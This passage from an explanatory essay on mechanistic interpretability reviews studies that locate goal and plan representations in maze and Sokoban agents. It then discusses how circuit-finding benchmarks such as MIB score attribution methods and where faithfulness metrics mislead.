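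The network has 15 convolutional layers. Each holds a stack of grids, called channels, whose cells correspond to places in the image. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells. The researchers found 11 of these channels in which the active cells followed the cheese.

If these channels affect the agent by tracking the cheese, copying in their activations from another maze should often change the agent's action when the cheese is elsewhere in that maze, but not when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

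Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze. The researchers scored this by the typical probability of each move along the route to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese's location too.

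These channels, which Mini and colleagues call goal representations, may only pass the location of the cheese to the rest of the network. When the copied activations indicated cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored it, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The choice between cheese and corner therefore seems to depend on other parts of the network. Likewise, a component that registers a defection in a game-playing agent could have a large effect on forgiveness even if the decision to forgive depends on other parts of the network.

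Each steering vector worked either when added or when subtracted, but not both. Subtracting a "cheese vector" (the activations with cheese minus those without) made the agent seek the cheese less, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent when added but did not repel it when subtracted. Someone who had tried only the ineffective operation might have wrongly dismissed either vector.

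All these interventions were on the same layer. They show that 11 channels in that layer can partly control the agent's destination, but they don't show that this layer controls it better than neighbouring layers do.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the three layers of an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent runs through all three layers three times before each move.

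Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes to predict from these numbers how the agent would next step onto a square and which way it would next push a box off it, if at all. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, and about equally well at all three layers. Their predictions for the whole board formed recognisable routes. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was working out a plan.

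To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the results with those from vectors of similar size taken from untrained, random probes.

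| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

For the agent's route, the random probes' success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of the five must have worked quite often. The box result at layer 3 is more convincing because random probes hardly ever succeeded there. Bush and colleagues also intervened in the opposite direction, pushing the agent towards correct solutions in levels it normally fails, and report that this supported their account.

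Calling layer 3 the planning layer would be a mistake, because interventions worked at every layer. The last layer in this design also feeds back into the first, so "early" and "late" mean less than they do in a transformer.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent with the same design in more detail. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and classified 59 as "path channels", which store the future movements of the agent or the boxes. To test this, they erased what selected channels remembered from the previous step but let those channels respond to the current board.

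| Channels whose memory was erased | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row compares equal numbers of channels, because removing 59 might do more damage than removing 37 regardless of what they store. In that comparison, erasing path channels still did about four times as much harm as erasing the others.

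Editing the path channels could also make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time, compared with 83% when using a probe's direction. Editing the agent channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one. This fits the results for the agent's movements well, but for boxes the probe did almost as well as the channels.

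The researchers used the weights to explain how the plan grows. Some connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and others let the stronger of two competing routes suppress the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two equally good routes stayed active together, as expected from this account. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and strengthening the route-extending connections by 40% helped it solve a 40-by-40 board. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

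The number of layers also affects when a plan appears. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a four-layer Sokoban agent started with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two solved almost the same share of levels. The two-layer agent apparently kept planning during its first few moves. Agents that behave alike can therefore differ in whether they plan in a single step or over several.

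### Why these attributions held up

The maze and Sokoban studies succeeded partly because the behaviours they examined were easy to define. A route is much more precise than a trait such as "forgiving", and the researchers could say before each intervention which route the agent should take. They also checked for two kinds of failure in each study. The maze agent should change course when the copied cheese location changed and keep its course when it didn't, and it should be possible to steer the Sokoban agent toward both worse and better plans.

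A similar test is possible for forgiveness. If a component encodes whether a defection was accidental, copying its activation from an "accidental" prompt into a "deliberate" one should make the agent cooperate. Copying it from another "deliberate" prompt, with a different history or payoffs, should not. If both copies change the agent's move equally often, the component probably encodes something else.

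### Scoring methods against known circuits

Benchmarks let researchers compare many methods at once. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests how well methods find the circuit behind a behaviour, including the connections between its components. Most of the test cases are ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown, but one is a model that the researchers trained to complete sentences with the right name using a circuit they had specified, following the earlier benchmark InterpBench.

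For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance. For the other models, the benchmark keeps only the circuit intact, replaces everything else with activations from a different prompt, and measures

faithfulness = (d(circuit) − d(nothing)) / (d(full model) − d(nothing))

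where d is the logit gap between the right answer and the answer to the other prompt. The researchers calculate this for circuits of many sizes. One summary, CPR, is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The other, CMD, is the average distance from 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit: ranking score | GPT-2 on the name task: CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
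| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating all patches from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several activation values | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching each connection gave the best result on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, where it did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because patching is slow, so they used fewer examples, and because the effect of one connection may not predict the effect of removing several together. One model with a known circuit is too few to rank methods, but the result shows that a nearly perfect faithfulness score in one model is weak evidence that the method will find the true circuit in another.

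The choice between CPR and CMD also matters. Suppose half of a method's circuits produce twice the full model's logit gap and the other half produce no gap. CPR, the average faithfulness, is 1, as it would be for perfect circuits, but CMD is also 1, as it would be for circuits that restore none of the gap.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports mostly modest gains in a competition on the benchmark. Averaging several methods' rankings raised the best CPR on GPT-2's name task from 2.30 to 2.43. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

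*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that currently leads on CPR, with an average of 5.6 on the official leaderboard compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains a ranking of components directly, by keeping a different number of top-ranked components at each step and rewarding rankings that preserve the right answer. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, so they are hardly faithful copies of it. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the score.

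*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes most of the method's lead on CPR to this overshoot. Its own circuits had an average CMD of about 0.24 over 12 combinations of model and task, while those of the CPR leader had about 0.92, close to the score for restoring nothing. A third method, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and came second on the other two. No single method is best at present. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining why an agent forgives, because a circuit that makes the agent five times as forgiving as it normally is doesn't describe the agent's normal behaviour.

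A circuit that scores perfectly may still not be the one researchers expect. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search methods on GPT-2's name task, which has a widely accepted circuit, and tested each resulting circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. One method's circuit scored a perfect 1.000, but none of its top heads belonged to the accepted circuit. The method that recovered the most accepted heads, two thirds of them, scored only 0.217. The accepted circuit may not be the only correct one, since several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

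Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two circuits scores higher on faithfulness. They started with known circuits in ten models and published circuits for four tasks, and swapped some components for others to make alternatives of equal size. They counted the better circuit in each pair as the one that more often reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts.

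When activations were replaced with ones from other prompts, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Replacing them with zeros sometimes gave a far higher rate. In a task where GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one, the worse circuit scored higher in 53% of pairs under zero ablation, and was on average 26 percentage points worse. Among circuits that four common search methods found in the published tasks, the rate was 13% to 24% even with activations from other prompts.

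The comparison somewhat favours replacement from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to decide which circuit was better. Their explanation is that replacing the rest of the network gives the remaining components unusual inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. Restoring a few of the model's normal signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices, which supports this explanation, though they had selected those cases.

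Models with known circuits are still scarce. Tan et al. (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, add eight such models to InterpBench and test whether a method trained on some circuits can find others. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to score explanations of what each component does, which most benchmarks do not test. These scores are more relevant to labels like "decision layer", which describe a layer's role as well as its location.

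MIB's circuit tasks cover names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but no social dilemmas. Researchers could build such a task by training a small transformer to forgive accidental defections through a specified circuit, in which one head in layer 2 detects the word "accidental" and a feed-forward block in layer 5 turns that signal into cooperation. They could then train more copies with the same behaviour in other layers, so that a method that attributed it to "late layers" in every copy would fail the test.
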